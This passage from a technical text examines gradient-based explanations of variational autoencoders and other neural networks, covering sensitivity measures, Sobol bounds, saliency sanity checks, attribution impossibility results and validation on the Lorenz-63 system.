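Setting the latent noise to zero removes only the variation in the first row. Suppose two training runs of the power plant model give pathwise derivatives of −1.8 − 0.6ε and −1.4 − 0.2ε megawatts per degree. With ε at zero, the derivative is always −1.8 for the first network and −1.4 for the second.

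## Gradient explanations of variational autoencoders in practice

Researchers have used gradients to explain variational autoencoders in materials science, genetics, image inspection and network security. Many of these models only reconstruct their input, so they have no prediction or class score to differentiate, and the analyst has to construct another quantity. The studies also handle latent noise in different ways, and several do not report how.

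### Solar cells and five material variables

Molamohammadi, Rezaei-Shoshtari and Quitoriano (2020), in *Jacobian of Generative Models for Sensitivity Analysis of Photovoltaic Device Processes*, studied which of five material variables most affects the efficiency and fill factor of gallium arsenide solar cells. Fill factor is a measure of quality calculated from a cell's current-voltage curve. Two of the five variables are concentrations of dopants, impurities that control how the material conducts. The other three describe how quickly charge carriers are lost inside the cell and at its front and rear surfaces.

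The data came from 20,000 simulated cells. A conditional variational autoencoder received each curve along with the material variables, compressed the curve into four latent variables, and reconstructed it. Another network, trained at the same time, predicted efficiency and fill factor from the four latent variables and the five material variables.

Molamohammadi and colleagues differentiated this second network's outputs with respect to the material variables, squared the derivatives and averaged them over the data. The results were close to Sobol indices, which use sampling to estimate how much of the output's variance each input accounts for. Both methods ranked the donor dopant in the bulk of the cell first for efficiency and fill factor, as expected from semiconductor theory.

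The study does not specify whether the latent variables were sampled or set to their means, or which function was used to compute the Sobol indices. If that function was the trained network, the agreement shows only that the two methods give similar results for the same network, not that the network responds to the materials as the simulator does.

#### Partial and total derivatives

The quality network receives z and the material variables side by side, so its derivative with respect to a material variable is only the direct part of the effect. It leaves out the part that passes through z, which the encoder computes from the material variables and the curve. In a two-line model with material variables c and d, this omission changes the ranking:

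z = 2c
y = 3c + 2d − 2z

With z fixed, the derivative of y is 3 with respect to c and 2 with respect to d, so c ranks first. But raising c by 1 also raises z by 2, which lowers y by 4. The total derivative with respect to c is therefore 3 − 4 = −1, so d ranks first and the effect of c changes from positive to negative.

For the solar cells, with x as the curve and the noise held fixed, the total derivative is

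dy/dc = ∂y/∂c + ∂y/∂z · (∂z/∂c + ∂z/∂x · dx/dc).

Molamohammadi and colleagues used only the first term. Backpropagation through the encoder would give the other derivatives except dx/dc, the effect of the material on the curve. An analyst could estimate dx/dc by rerunning the simulator with slightly different materials.

The omission may be harmless. The five variables determine the simulated curve, so the decoder could in principle reconstruct it without z, and the training penalty discourages unnecessary information in z. If the quality network does not use z, the partial and total derivatives are equal. The partial derivative is also correct for a new design if z is drawn from the same prior for every material, because z then does not depend on c. Molamohammadi and colleagues do not report how much the predictions relied on z, so the size of the missing part is unknown.

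#### The accuracy of the quality network

The study compared the autoencoder, at four penalty weights, with a plain network that received only the material variables. The table gives mean squared errors on the validation data, in the units of the study:

| Task | Autoencoder | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the curve | 2.81 to 3.83 | 36.07 |
| Predicting efficiency and fill factor | 1.45 to 1.53 | 0.178 |

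The autoencoder predictably does better on the curves, because its encoder receives the curve it has to reconstruct. On quality, the output that Molamohammadi and colleagues differentiated, its squared error was about eight times that of the plain network, so its typical error was nearly three times as large, although they call this performance competitive.

The plain network would have been a better choice for the sensitivity analysis. It predicted quality more accurately, and its gradient with respect to the material variables is a total derivative because it has no encoder. Comparing the two networks' rankings would also have shown whether the latent variables affected the ranking.

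### Choosing a number to differentiate

Backpropagation has to start from a single number. An autoencoder for images has thousands of output pixels and many latent variables, which usually have no names, so it is less obvious which number to choose than in a network that predicts a solar cell's efficiency.

#### A concept in place of a class

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, use examples to replace the missing class score. To find the pixels relevant to smiling, for instance, their method works as follows:

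1. Encode photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces.
2. Subtract the average latent code of the unsmiling faces from that of the smiling faces. The result is a concept vector v.
3. Encode the photograph to be explained and compute the dot product of its latent code with the concept vector, Σⱼ vⱼzⱼ. This is the concept score.
4. Backpropagate from the concept score to the pixels.

Brocki and Chung treat the latent code as a single vector and do not discuss noise. The concept score is linear in z, so setting the noise to zero would give the score's average gradient.

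In one experiment, an autoencoder with 400 latent variables was trained on about 200,000 celebrity faces. The explanation maps for hats and eyebrows highlighted the expected regions. However, these maps came from guided backpropagation and rectified gradients, which block parts of the gradient to make the picture cleaner, so the maps do not show the actual derivative.

Brocki and Chung found a serious weakness when they added blue squares to some photographs and black squares to others, and computed a concept vector for each colour. For both colours, the concept scores clearly separated images with a square from those without. The map highlighted the blue square but only parts of the black square's edges. Since the concept score had detected the black square, Brocki and Chung attribute the failure to the gradient calculation.

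They also applied the method to unlabeled gene activity data from a slice of mouse olfactory bulb. They built each concept vector from 50 genes whose latent codes correlated with that of a gene known to be active in one layer of the tissue. The resulting maps appeared to match the layers, but they checked this only by eye.

*SALVE* (2025) replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with one latent feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity using a small number of active features. The method needs no labelled examples, but the user still has to work out what the feature means.

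#### The latent code itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a score that needs neither labels nor a choice of latent variable. They compute the latent code h(x) of the input, hold a copy of it fixed, and differentiate the inner product

Σⱼ hⱼ(x) · hⱼ(x̃)

with respect to x̃ at x̃ = x. Latent variables with larger values therefore get more weight. The method works with integrated gradients and other attribution methods as well as plain derivatives. In tests on encoders for digits, heartbeats and photographs, masking the highest-scoring inputs changed the latent code much more than masking random ones.

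Adding up the latent variables would be less reliable. Suppose an image has latent means of 2 and −1, and brightening a pixel raises both at a rate of 0.5. The derivative of their sum is 1, while the derivative of the inner product is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the modeller reverses the sign of the second latent variable and adjusts the decoder to match, the autoencoder works as before. The derivative of the sum is now 0, but the derivative of the inner product is still 0.5.

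#### The training objective

An autoencoder's training objective is also a single number. With a standard normal prior, the penalty for one latent variable is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

and its derivative with respect to an input is

μ ∂μ/∂xᵢ + (σ − 1/σ) ∂σ/∂xᵢ.

The first term is the gradient of the inner product if h is the latent mean. The second term measures how the input affects the encoder's uncertainty. The formula contains no ε, so the gradient is the same on every run. Unlike the zero-noise gradient of a decoder's output, it includes the slope of σ.

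*Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders* (2019) uses the gradient of this penalty to find abnormal pixels. The idea is that an autoencoder trained on normal images will penalise whatever makes a new image unusual. The paper also considers the gradients of the reconstruction term and of the whole objective, and the penalty gradient multiplied by the reconstruction error. But *Unsupervised anomaly localization using VAE and beta-VAE* (Zhou, Deng and Wu, 2020) found that the reliability of the penalty gradient depended entirely on the dataset and the autoencoder's settings.

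In *GEE*, Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2019) differentiated the whole objective to explain suspicious internet traffic. Their autoencoder received 53 features of the traffic from one internet address over three minutes, such as the average packet size. For each type of attack, they averaged the gradients of known examples to make a "fingerprint", then looked for new traffic with a similar gradient.

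They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Across five types of attack, the fingerprints averaged 0.962, compared with 0.947 for the reconstruction error. The fingerprints did better on spam and port scans but worse on botnets, where their AUC was 0.914, compared with 0.936 for the reconstruction error. The comparison favours the fingerprints because they used labelled attacks, while the reconstruction error did not.

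Nguyen and colleagues drew several values of z to estimate the objective during training, but they do not say how they handled the noise when computing the explanations.

#### Every output at once

To measure how strongly a latent variable affects the whole reconstructed image, an analyst can multiply each output by an independent standard normal random number, add the results, and backpropagate from the total. Over many repetitions with new random numbers, the average squared derivative of the total with respect to the latent variable approaches the sum of the squared derivatives of the individual outputs. For two outputs with derivatives of 3 and 4, the average approaches 25.

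*RB-LDC* (2026) uses this technique to measure an image decoder's sensitivity to errors in its latent code without a separate backward pass for every pixel. The technique's random numbers only help with the calculation and are unrelated to the model's latent noise.

### Attention maps from a sampled latent code

*Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, adapts Grad-CAM to show which parts of an image affect each latent variable:

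1. Encode the image and draw z = μ + σε.
2. Backpropagate from one latent variable zᵢ to the encoder's last convolutional layer, which consists of several feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on. Each is a coarse grid that records where the network found a particular pattern.
3. Average the derivative of zᵢ over all positions in each feature map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: Mᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).
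5. Repeat for every latent variable, and average the maps if a single overall map is needed.

The map Mᵢ combines derivatives with the values of the feature maps, so it is closer to gradient times input than to a pure sensitivity. It describes only the encoder, so a latent variable can have a clear map even if the decoder's output does not depend on it.

#### What the random draw adds

The feature maps do not depend on the noise, so the effect of sampling is easy to calculate. Let Uᵢ be the weighted sum of feature maps obtained by differentiating μᵢ, and Vᵢ the corresponding sum for σᵢ. Then

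Mᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ + εᵢVᵢ).

Sampling therefore adds a random multiple of the map for σ. At a position where Uᵢ = 1 and Vᵢ = 2, the latent mean gives 1, a draw of ε = 1 gives 3, and a draw of ε = −1 gives 0.

Averaging over many draws before removing negative values also gives 1, so sampling adds nothing in that case. Averaging the finished maps gives about 1.40, because the negative values have already become zero. Showing Uᵢ and Vᵢ separately would be clearer, because one shows what affects the latent mean and the other what affects the encoder's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues note that repeated sampling gives a distribution of maps, but leave how best to display it to future work.

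#### Finding anomalies

For anomaly detection, Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders on normal images only. They report that they got their results by adding up all the latent means and backpropagating from the sum. This method uses no random draw, but the resulting map can change if the modeller reverses the sign of a latent variable, as in the earlier example.

On video of a pedestrian walkway, where the anomalies included cars and bicycles, the maps had a pixel-level AUC of 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the layer. The difference between each frame and its reconstruction had an AUC of 0.86.

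Liu and colleagues also claimed state-of-the-art results on MVTec-AD, a dataset of defects in 15 kinds of object and material, but their own figures only partly support this. The maps had the highest AUC for six of the ten objects but only one of the five textures. The maps' average AUC was about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of an ordinary autoencoder trained to preserve the structure of the image.

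*Paper Replication*, a report for a 2020 reproducibility challenge, found similar results on handwritten digits. But the method did worse than the replicators' own baseline on the walkway video, and their MVTec-AD results did not support the state-of-the-art claim. The original code covered only the digit experiments, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap.

Researchers also disagree about whether an anomaly should make the gradient larger or smaller. Silva-Rodríguez, Naranjo and Dolz (2022), in *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation*, point out that Liu and colleagues expect larger gradients, while another group expects smaller ones because the encoder has learned to focus on normal patterns. After experiments on brain images, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues removed the gradients from their method and used the encoder's feature maps directly.

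#### Separating the latent variables

Liu and colleagues also used the maps to encourage disentanglement, which means that each latent variable tracks a different property, such as an object's position or size. They added a penalty for overlap between the maps A and B of two latent variables:

2 · Σ min(A, B) / Σ(A + B).

The sums run over all positions. The penalty is 0 if the maps do not overlap and 1 if they are identical.

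On images of simple shapes, this raised the best disentanglement score of an existing method, FactorVAE, from about 0.82 to 0.90 at a similar reconstruction error. The replicators found a smaller improvement over the baseline.

Whether latent variables have separate saliency maps is a poor test of disentanglement. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the maps of the latent means in 120 variational autoencoders for each of two datasets, varying the strength of the penalty that encourages disentanglement. A stronger penalty correlated weakly with less similar maps for digits (a rank correlation of −0.15), but with more similar maps for simple shapes (0.43). One likely reason is that an encoder can use the same edges to determine both a shape's position and its size.

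### Ranking the latent variables of image generators

Gradients can also rank the latent variables by their effect on an output. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) used this ranking to find weaknesses in image classifiers. They connected a classifier to StyleGAN, a network that generates images from random numbers and has no encoder. They differentiated the classifier's score with respect to 9,088 latent channels, which control features such as glasses, eyebrows and lighting.

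For each of 50 random faces, they computed the gradient at the latent values that had produced the image, without setting the noise to zero or averaging over other faces. They ranked the channels by absolute derivative, then changed the top-ranked ones by a fixed amount to see how far the classifier's score fell:

| Ranking method | Average fall in score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.506 | 5.5 |
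| SmoothGrad, 10 noisy copies | 0.581 | 5.8 |
| Changing one channel at a time | 0.062 | 139.5 |

This check is useful because it tests the ranking with visible changes to the image. SmoothGrad's small advantage is weak evidence, since the standard deviations of the falls were about 1.2 to 1.3. The poor result for changing one channel at a time is surprising, because this method should approximate the plain gradient when the step size is suitable. The step size may have been unsuitable, or random noise inside the generator may have differed between runs.

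A decoder's measured sensitivity can depend on the size of the change to its latent code, even when the derivative is calculated correctly. *Information Is Not Implementation* (2026) measured how image decoders respond to small changes in their latent codes. When the change was 1% of the typical size of the latent values, one decoder was 51 times as sensitive to one group of latent directions as to another. At 4%, the ratio fell to 27. For some images, the derivative overstated the effect of even a 1% change by up to a factor of ten.

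*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies two further checks to a network for particle physics data. The study ranks directions in the network's internal activity by their squared derivatives, averaged over 8,000 events. It compares the derivatives with the effects of small finite changes, and keeps a direction only if it reappears in a separate set of events. The same checks would work for a variational autoencoder if the analyst uses the same noise before and after each change.

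## What a ranking at one point can and cannot show

A correctly computed gradient describes how one model responds, at one point, to small changes in its inputs. In the hand-worked network, the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, −2.5), so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.025. Doing both raises it by 0.005, because the effects of small changes add together. These numbers are correct regardless of the network's training data or how well it predicts. In a network with latent variables, the gradient is equally exact for the quantity the analyst differentiated, such as the zero-noise output or the mean output.

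People need further evidence for each of the broader conclusions they usually want to draw from a ranking: that it holds for other inputs, that it shows what the network relies on, and that it identifies what matters in the real power plant.

### Other points and larger changes

The function y = x² has a slope of 0 at x = 0, so a ranking computed there would put x last, even though moving x to 1 or −1 changes the output by 1. A ranking can also place an input too high. The slope of the earlier ripple, 0.01·sin(1000x), can reach 10, but its output never changes by more than 0.02.

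Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, call this dependence on the nominal point a deficiency of local measures. The remedy they survey is to average over the whole range of the inputs. Averaging signed slopes would not help with x², because its slopes between −1 and 1 average 0. The usual measure therefore squares the derivatives first:

νᵢ = E[(∂y/∂xᵢ)²],

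where E is the average over the distribution of the inputs. For y = x² with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, ν is 4/3.

Neural network researchers use the same quantity. In *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014) trace it to 1990s work on deleting unneeded inputs and to brain imaging, where a list of these averages is called a sensitivity map. The NeuralSens package reports the root-mean-square derivative, which is the square root of ν with the rows of the dataset as the distribution.

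#### Sobol indices

The best-known global measures, Sobol indices, do not use derivatives. They divide up the variance V of the output when all the inputs vary independently. Each input has two indices:

- The main index is Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / V. It is the share of the variance that remains after averaging the output over all the other inputs, so that only xᵢ varies.
- The total index is E[Var(y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / V. It is the variance that xᵢ causes while the other inputs stay fixed, averaged over their values, as a share of V. It includes the effects that xᵢ has in combination with other inputs.

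For y = x₁x₂, where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each main index is 0 and each total index is 1. Changing one input has no effect on y averaged over the other, but once the other is fixed at a nonzero value, the first input alone determines y.

We can treat the noise in a stochastic network as another input. If y = xε, the main index of x is 0, because the mean output is 0 for every x, while its total index is 1. The main index depends only on the distribution of outputs at each x, but the total index, like the pathwise derivative, also depends on the formula that turns the noise into z.

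#### What the derivatives say about the variance

For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, an inequality links the two kinds of measure:

total index of xᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π²V).

The proof uses the fact that the variance of a function of one variable on the interval from 0 to 1 is at most its average squared slope divided by π², so the function can vary a lot only if it is steep somewhere. The function cos(πx) reaches this limit, with a variance of ½ and an average squared slope of π²/2. The inequality follows from fixing every input except xᵢ, applying this bound, averaging over the other inputs and dividing by V.

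For a normal input with standard deviation σᵢ, the bound is σᵢ²νᵢ / V, which is the average square of the earlier scaled score (the derivative times the standard deviation) divided by the output's variance. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives an example with two normal inputs in which the bound and the total index both equal ½. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the bound to a broad class of continuous distributions, each with its own constant.

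The inequality justifies screening. If νᵢ is small enough, the total index must also be small, and the analyst can fix xᵢ at a typical value with little effect on the network's output over that range. A large νᵢ proves nothing. Take

y = x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000x₂),

with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Input | Mean squared derivative | Upper bound on total index | Actual total index |
|---|---|---|---|
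| x₁ | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9994 |
| x₂ | 50 | 61 | 0.0006 |

The mean squared derivative ranks x₂ far above x₁, although x₁ accounts for nearly all the variance. Both bounds are useless here because they are at least 1, and no total index can be greater than 1.

According to Kucherenko and Iooss, the two rankings tend to agree for linear and nearly linear functions but can be very different for highly nonlinear ones. They also agree for some products. In one test function, a product of eight factors with one input each, the actual total indices ranged from 0.788 for the first input to about 0.0001 for each of the last four. Each input's bound was nearly five times its actual index, so the order was the same. The bounds for the last four inputs were about 0.0005, low enough that an analyst could safely have dropped those inputs.

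Kucherenko and Iooss also calculate lower bounds, which sometimes prove that one input outranks another. In the same example, the fourth input has a total index of at least 0.0017, which proves that it matters more than any of the last four. The first input's index lies between 0.17 and 3.8, and the second's between 0.04 and 1.2. Both bounds are higher for the first input, which does matter more, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove this order.

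Derivatives are useful for screening because backpropagation computes them with little computation, while the usual estimate of the total indices needs an extra run for each input at each point. Derivative averages also tend to converge with fewer points. In a test with four inputs, the estimated bounds were valid with about 30 points or more.

The Morris method, an older screening technique, takes larger steps. At random points, the analyst raises one input and divides the change in the output by the size of the step. In the example with the sine wave, a step of 0.25 gives a ratio of 1 for x₁ and at most 0.08 for x₂, which ranks the inputs correctly. Kucherenko and Iooss consider it a drawback that the method cannot account correctly for features much narrower than the step, but in this example the analyst would want to ignore those features.

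#### Inputs that change together

A ranking of single inputs, whether local or global, can also miss what happens when several inputs change at once. Koyamada and colleagues average the products of each pair of derivatives as well as the squares, which gives a matrix K with entries

Kᵢⱼ = E[∂y/∂xᵢ · ∂y/∂xⱼ].

The leading eigenvector of K is the combination of input changes to which the network is most sensitive on average. For the hand-worked network, with (2, 1) and (1, 2) as the only data points, the mean squared derivatives are 4.5 for x₁ and 3.25 for x₂, and the off-diagonal entry is −3.75. The leading direction is (0.76, −0.65), which raises x₁ and lowers x₂, and the mean squared derivative along it is 7.7. Along the perpendicular direction, which raises both inputs, it is 0.07. The two separate scores show that both inputs matter, but not that raising them together has almost no effect.

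Global averages work best when each input has a fixed meaning, as a temperature does. Koyamada and colleagues point out that the digits in a standard handwriting dataset vary in position and slant, so the same pixel may be part of a stroke in one image and part of the background in another. An average over such images is hard to interpret.

### What the network relies on

An explanation of what a network relies on should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

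In the parameter randomisation test, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new maps with the original. In the data randomisation test, the analyst shuffles the training labels and trains another network on them. Large networks can memorise random labels, so this network reaches more than 95% accuracy on its training data but does no better than guessing on new data. If the maps change little in either test, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned.

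Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any trained model. An edge detector's output can look like a convincing explanation because the outlined object is often the one the network recognised.

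The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The maps from random networks still resembled the originals, both by eye and by rank correlation of absolute values. But when the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

#### The dispute over the comparison

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, objected to an early version of this work. In *A Note About*, they show that the apparent similarity came from how the comparison was set up. With a black baseline, black pixels always get a contribution of zero, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image. These shared zeros alone raise the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 when the same half of their entries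 is set to zero.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4. Each map is an average gradient multiplied by the same pixel values, and two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same image have a correlation of about 0.42. The remaining correlation therefore does not show that the method ignores the weights. Sundararajan and Taly studied only one method on one dataset, and they do not claim to have shown that its explanations are trustworthy.

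Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a different objection, to the choice of images. A random network and a trained one may both respond to a single centred object, so similar maps do not prove that the method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this test, because their maps highlighted the relevant object when the network was trained and covered both objects when it was random.

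They conclude that the tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. It is no surprise that the plain gradient passes, because it is the derivative of the function that the weights define and has to change when that function changes. In a linear network, it consists of the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass responds to random weights. Passing the tests rules out an explanation that ignores the model, but it does not establish that the top-ranked inputs are the ones that led to the network's decision.

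#### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

In the earlier two-class example, subtracting 4x₁ from both class scores changes the derivatives of A's score from 4 and 1 to 0 and 1. Ranked by these derivatives, x₁ falls from first to last, but the class probabilities stay the same because both scores change by the same amount.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, ask why the gradients of class scores look sensible if they can be changed so freely. They hypothesize that a classifier also acts as a rough model of its images. If the exponential of a class score measures how typical an image is of that class, the gradient of the score indicates which changes would make the image more typical. A saliency map could then resemble the object because the network has partly learned what such objects look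 like, rather than because those pixels distinguish one class from another.

They tested this by training image classifiers with an extra term that brings the class scores closer to a true model of the images. This made the gradients more structured and better at explaining the network, and pushing the scores away from such a model had the opposite effect. In one experiment with 100 classes, the extra term lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%, so the improvement in the gradients did not come from a more accurate classifier.

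Their argument also affects the removal tests described earlier. If the output is a class score, deleting pixels may lower it partly because the damaged image looks unusual. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

Differentiating the probabilities or the loss removes the effect of a function added to all the scores, but a small, rapid ripple in any output can still change its gradient while barely changing its value. Someone could use such a ripple to hide a network's dependence on an input. The gradient would be correct for the altered network at that point, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a guide to which inputs the network uses.

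Someone can also manipulate an image with changes too small to see, drastically altering its attribution map while the prediction stays the same. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) starts from this finding. Its method divides each change in the output along the path from the baseline among the pixels according to the squared derivatives, and an adjustable setting makes the shares more equal. Across 11 image classifiers, the method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best one. Its average lead was only 0.44% in tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their scores.

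A gain in stability is therefore weak evidence of a better ranking. At its extreme, the setting gives every pixel the same share at every step, so the result is perfectly stable but doesn't show which pixels matter.

#### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the axioms that integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy make their scores unreliable for predicting what happens when an input changes, which is a common use of these scores. Both methods are often considered more reliable than the plain gradient because they satisfy more axioms.

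A case with one input shows why. Consider two networks:

- Network A computes y = x.
- Network B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1.5, then falls with a slope of −1, so it is back down to 2 at x = 2.

Networks A and B both give 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, any method whose contributions add up to the change in output must give x a contribution of 2 in both. But raising x slightly above 2 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, a difference that appears in the derivatives (1 for A and −1 for B) but not in the contributions.

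The theorem generalises this example under four conditions:

1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
3. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
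4. The network could be any member of a class rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and wants to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Any decision rule has a worst-case rate of correct answers over the networks in the class with the first behaviour, and another over those with the second. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, a total that flipping a coin also achieves.

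This theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, so Sarpong and Commey's description of the result as a conflict between desirable properties that no attribution method can escape is too broad. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reveals whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in an input, where how small depends on the network. For network B, a slope of −1 correctly predicts the effect of lowering x from 2 to 1.5, but not of lowering it to 0.

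A worst-case guarantee is a demanding standard because trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance. They studied simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. They showed that, for a range of baselines, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

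They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to judge whether raising an input raises the output, and whether the output responds unusually strongly to that input. They found the true answers by moving each input up and down by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. On the five tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method, including plain gradients, was about as accurate as guessing.

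The image result points to a limit of gradients too, since a change of 10% of a pixel's range may be too large for the slope at the original value to predict its effect. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, so their slopes could predict the effects of larger changes.

The theorem does not settle what scores can achieve when the user knows more about the network, for instance that it is nearly linear. Instead of relying on scores, the user can always change the input and run the network again, though this can take a lot of computation. In one example, where the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether any combination of 5% changes to ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%.

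#### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often rank the same inputs differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Part of this disagreement may come from the difference between sensitivities and contributions, but methods meant to measure the same kind of thing can also disagree. In experiments on the Lorenz-63 system, Higgs and colleagues compared gradient times input with three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Its correlation with two of them was 0.95, but its correlation with the third, which passes only positive contributions back through part of the network, was 0.68. When signs were ignored, the third correlation fell to 0.50.

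Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they work in different ways, for example when one uses a gradient and the other tests changes to the input directly. The two versions with a correlation of 0.95 both use nearly the same formula as gradient times input in a ReLU network, so they would share its errors.

### What matters in the world

A ranking that describes the network well may still not describe the world. Training compares the network's predictions with recorded outcomes, which don't include derivatives, so the network's derivatives are accurate only as far as the data and the network's design constrain them.

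#### Changes that never occur in the data

For the two thermometers that always agree, one network might compute x₁ and another 5x₁ − 4x₂. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (5, −4). The data neither support nor contradict the second network's strong negative slope for x₂, because they determine only what happens when the two readings rise together.

Few real inputs agree perfectly, but many are strongly correlated, and the data then determine some combinations of slopes much better than others. Suppose the plant network has a derivative of −1.2 megawatts per degree for temperature and −0.3 megawatts per unit for exhaust vacuum, and the vacuum rises by 1.5 units on average for each degree of warming. Predicted output then typically falls by 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.65 megawatts when the temperature rises by one degree. The records contain many examples of temperature and vacuum rising together, but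 may contain few of warming with no change in vacuum, which is what the separate derivative of −1.2 describes.

The global measures do not solve this problem, because the inequality between mean squared derivatives and Sobol indices assumes independent inputs. Scoring single inputs differently cannot fully solve it either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution can fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

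Higgs and colleagues similarly recommend changing physically coherent groups of variables together in weather and climate models, because physical laws link temperature, wind and pressure. Changing one of these alone at a single location can produce a physically impossible atmospheric state. Some researchers instead remove inputs until no remaining pair has a correlation of 0.5 or more, but this is hard to do with thousands of inputs.

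Retraining a network on only the top-ranked inputs can show that they contain enough information to predict well, but not that the other inputs lack it. In one air pollution study that Higgs and colleagues review, a small subset of the inputs received about 80% of the total relevance, and a network retrained on that subset predicted about as well as before. The discarded inputs might have worked equally well if they were correlated with the ones that remained.

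#### Causal effects

A large and stable derivative can still have the opposite sign to the causal effect. Many gas turbines have a heater that operators switch on in cold weather to keep ice from forming at the air intake. The heater reduces power output somewhat, but cold air raises it by more. Suppose a modeller gives a network the heater setting but not the air temperature. In the records, output is higher when the heater is on, so the network learns a positive slope. An operator who turned on the heater because of this slope would reduce output.

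None of the checks described so far would catch this mistake. The derivative is exact, the network does rely on the heater setting, and retrained copies would agree because they would learn the same pattern from the same records. Adding air temperature as an input would help if the records include some hours at the same temperature with the heater on and others with it off. Otherwise, the operators would have to run an experiment.

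#### Lorenz-63, where the true slopes are known

A network's gradients can rarely be checked against the true ones, which are usually unknown. Higgs and colleagues chose the Lorenz-63 system because its true gradients can be calculated from its equations. The network's three inputs are also the complete state of the system, so no hidden influence can distort what the network learns, and the true derivatives are causal effects.

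The state of the system moves around one of two lobes, shaped like butterfly wings, and occasionally crosses to the other. A small change to the state makes little difference to where it goes next if it is within a lobe, but can decide which lobe it ends up in if it is between them.

The network had three hidden ReLU layers and predicted the state a quarter of a time unit ahead. To get the true sensitivities, Higgs and colleagues differentiated the equations step by step over the same period. They also put these derivatives into the formulas for gradient times input and integrated gradients, so that each kind of score had a matching reference.

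The sizes of the scores correlated with the sizes of the matching reference values at 0.86 to 0.99, except for the one unusual version of relevance propagation. With mismatched references, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. Signs were less informative, since even mismatched scores and references had the same sign in about 65% to 76% of cases.

The most important finding is that, for six of the seven methods, the scores were closest to their references at states where the system responds much more strongly in some directions than in others. Such states are typical of the region between the lobes. The rank correlation between this imbalance and the error of the scores was between −0.46 and −0.80. The network's forecasts, however, were slightly worse at these states, with a rank correlation of 0.23 between the imbalance and the forecast error.

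Higgs and colleagues attribute this to how errors grow. Small errors stay small within a lobe, so a network can have many wrong slopes there and still forecast well. Between the lobes, wrong slopes would cause large errors, so training corrects them.

Two other factors may contribute. First, the study measured error by the angle between the network's scores and the reference, which is easier to keep small when one direction dominates the response. Second, the system visits states close to a curved surface in the three-dimensional input space, so the training data contain very few changes perpendicular to that surface and poorly determine the slopes in that direction.

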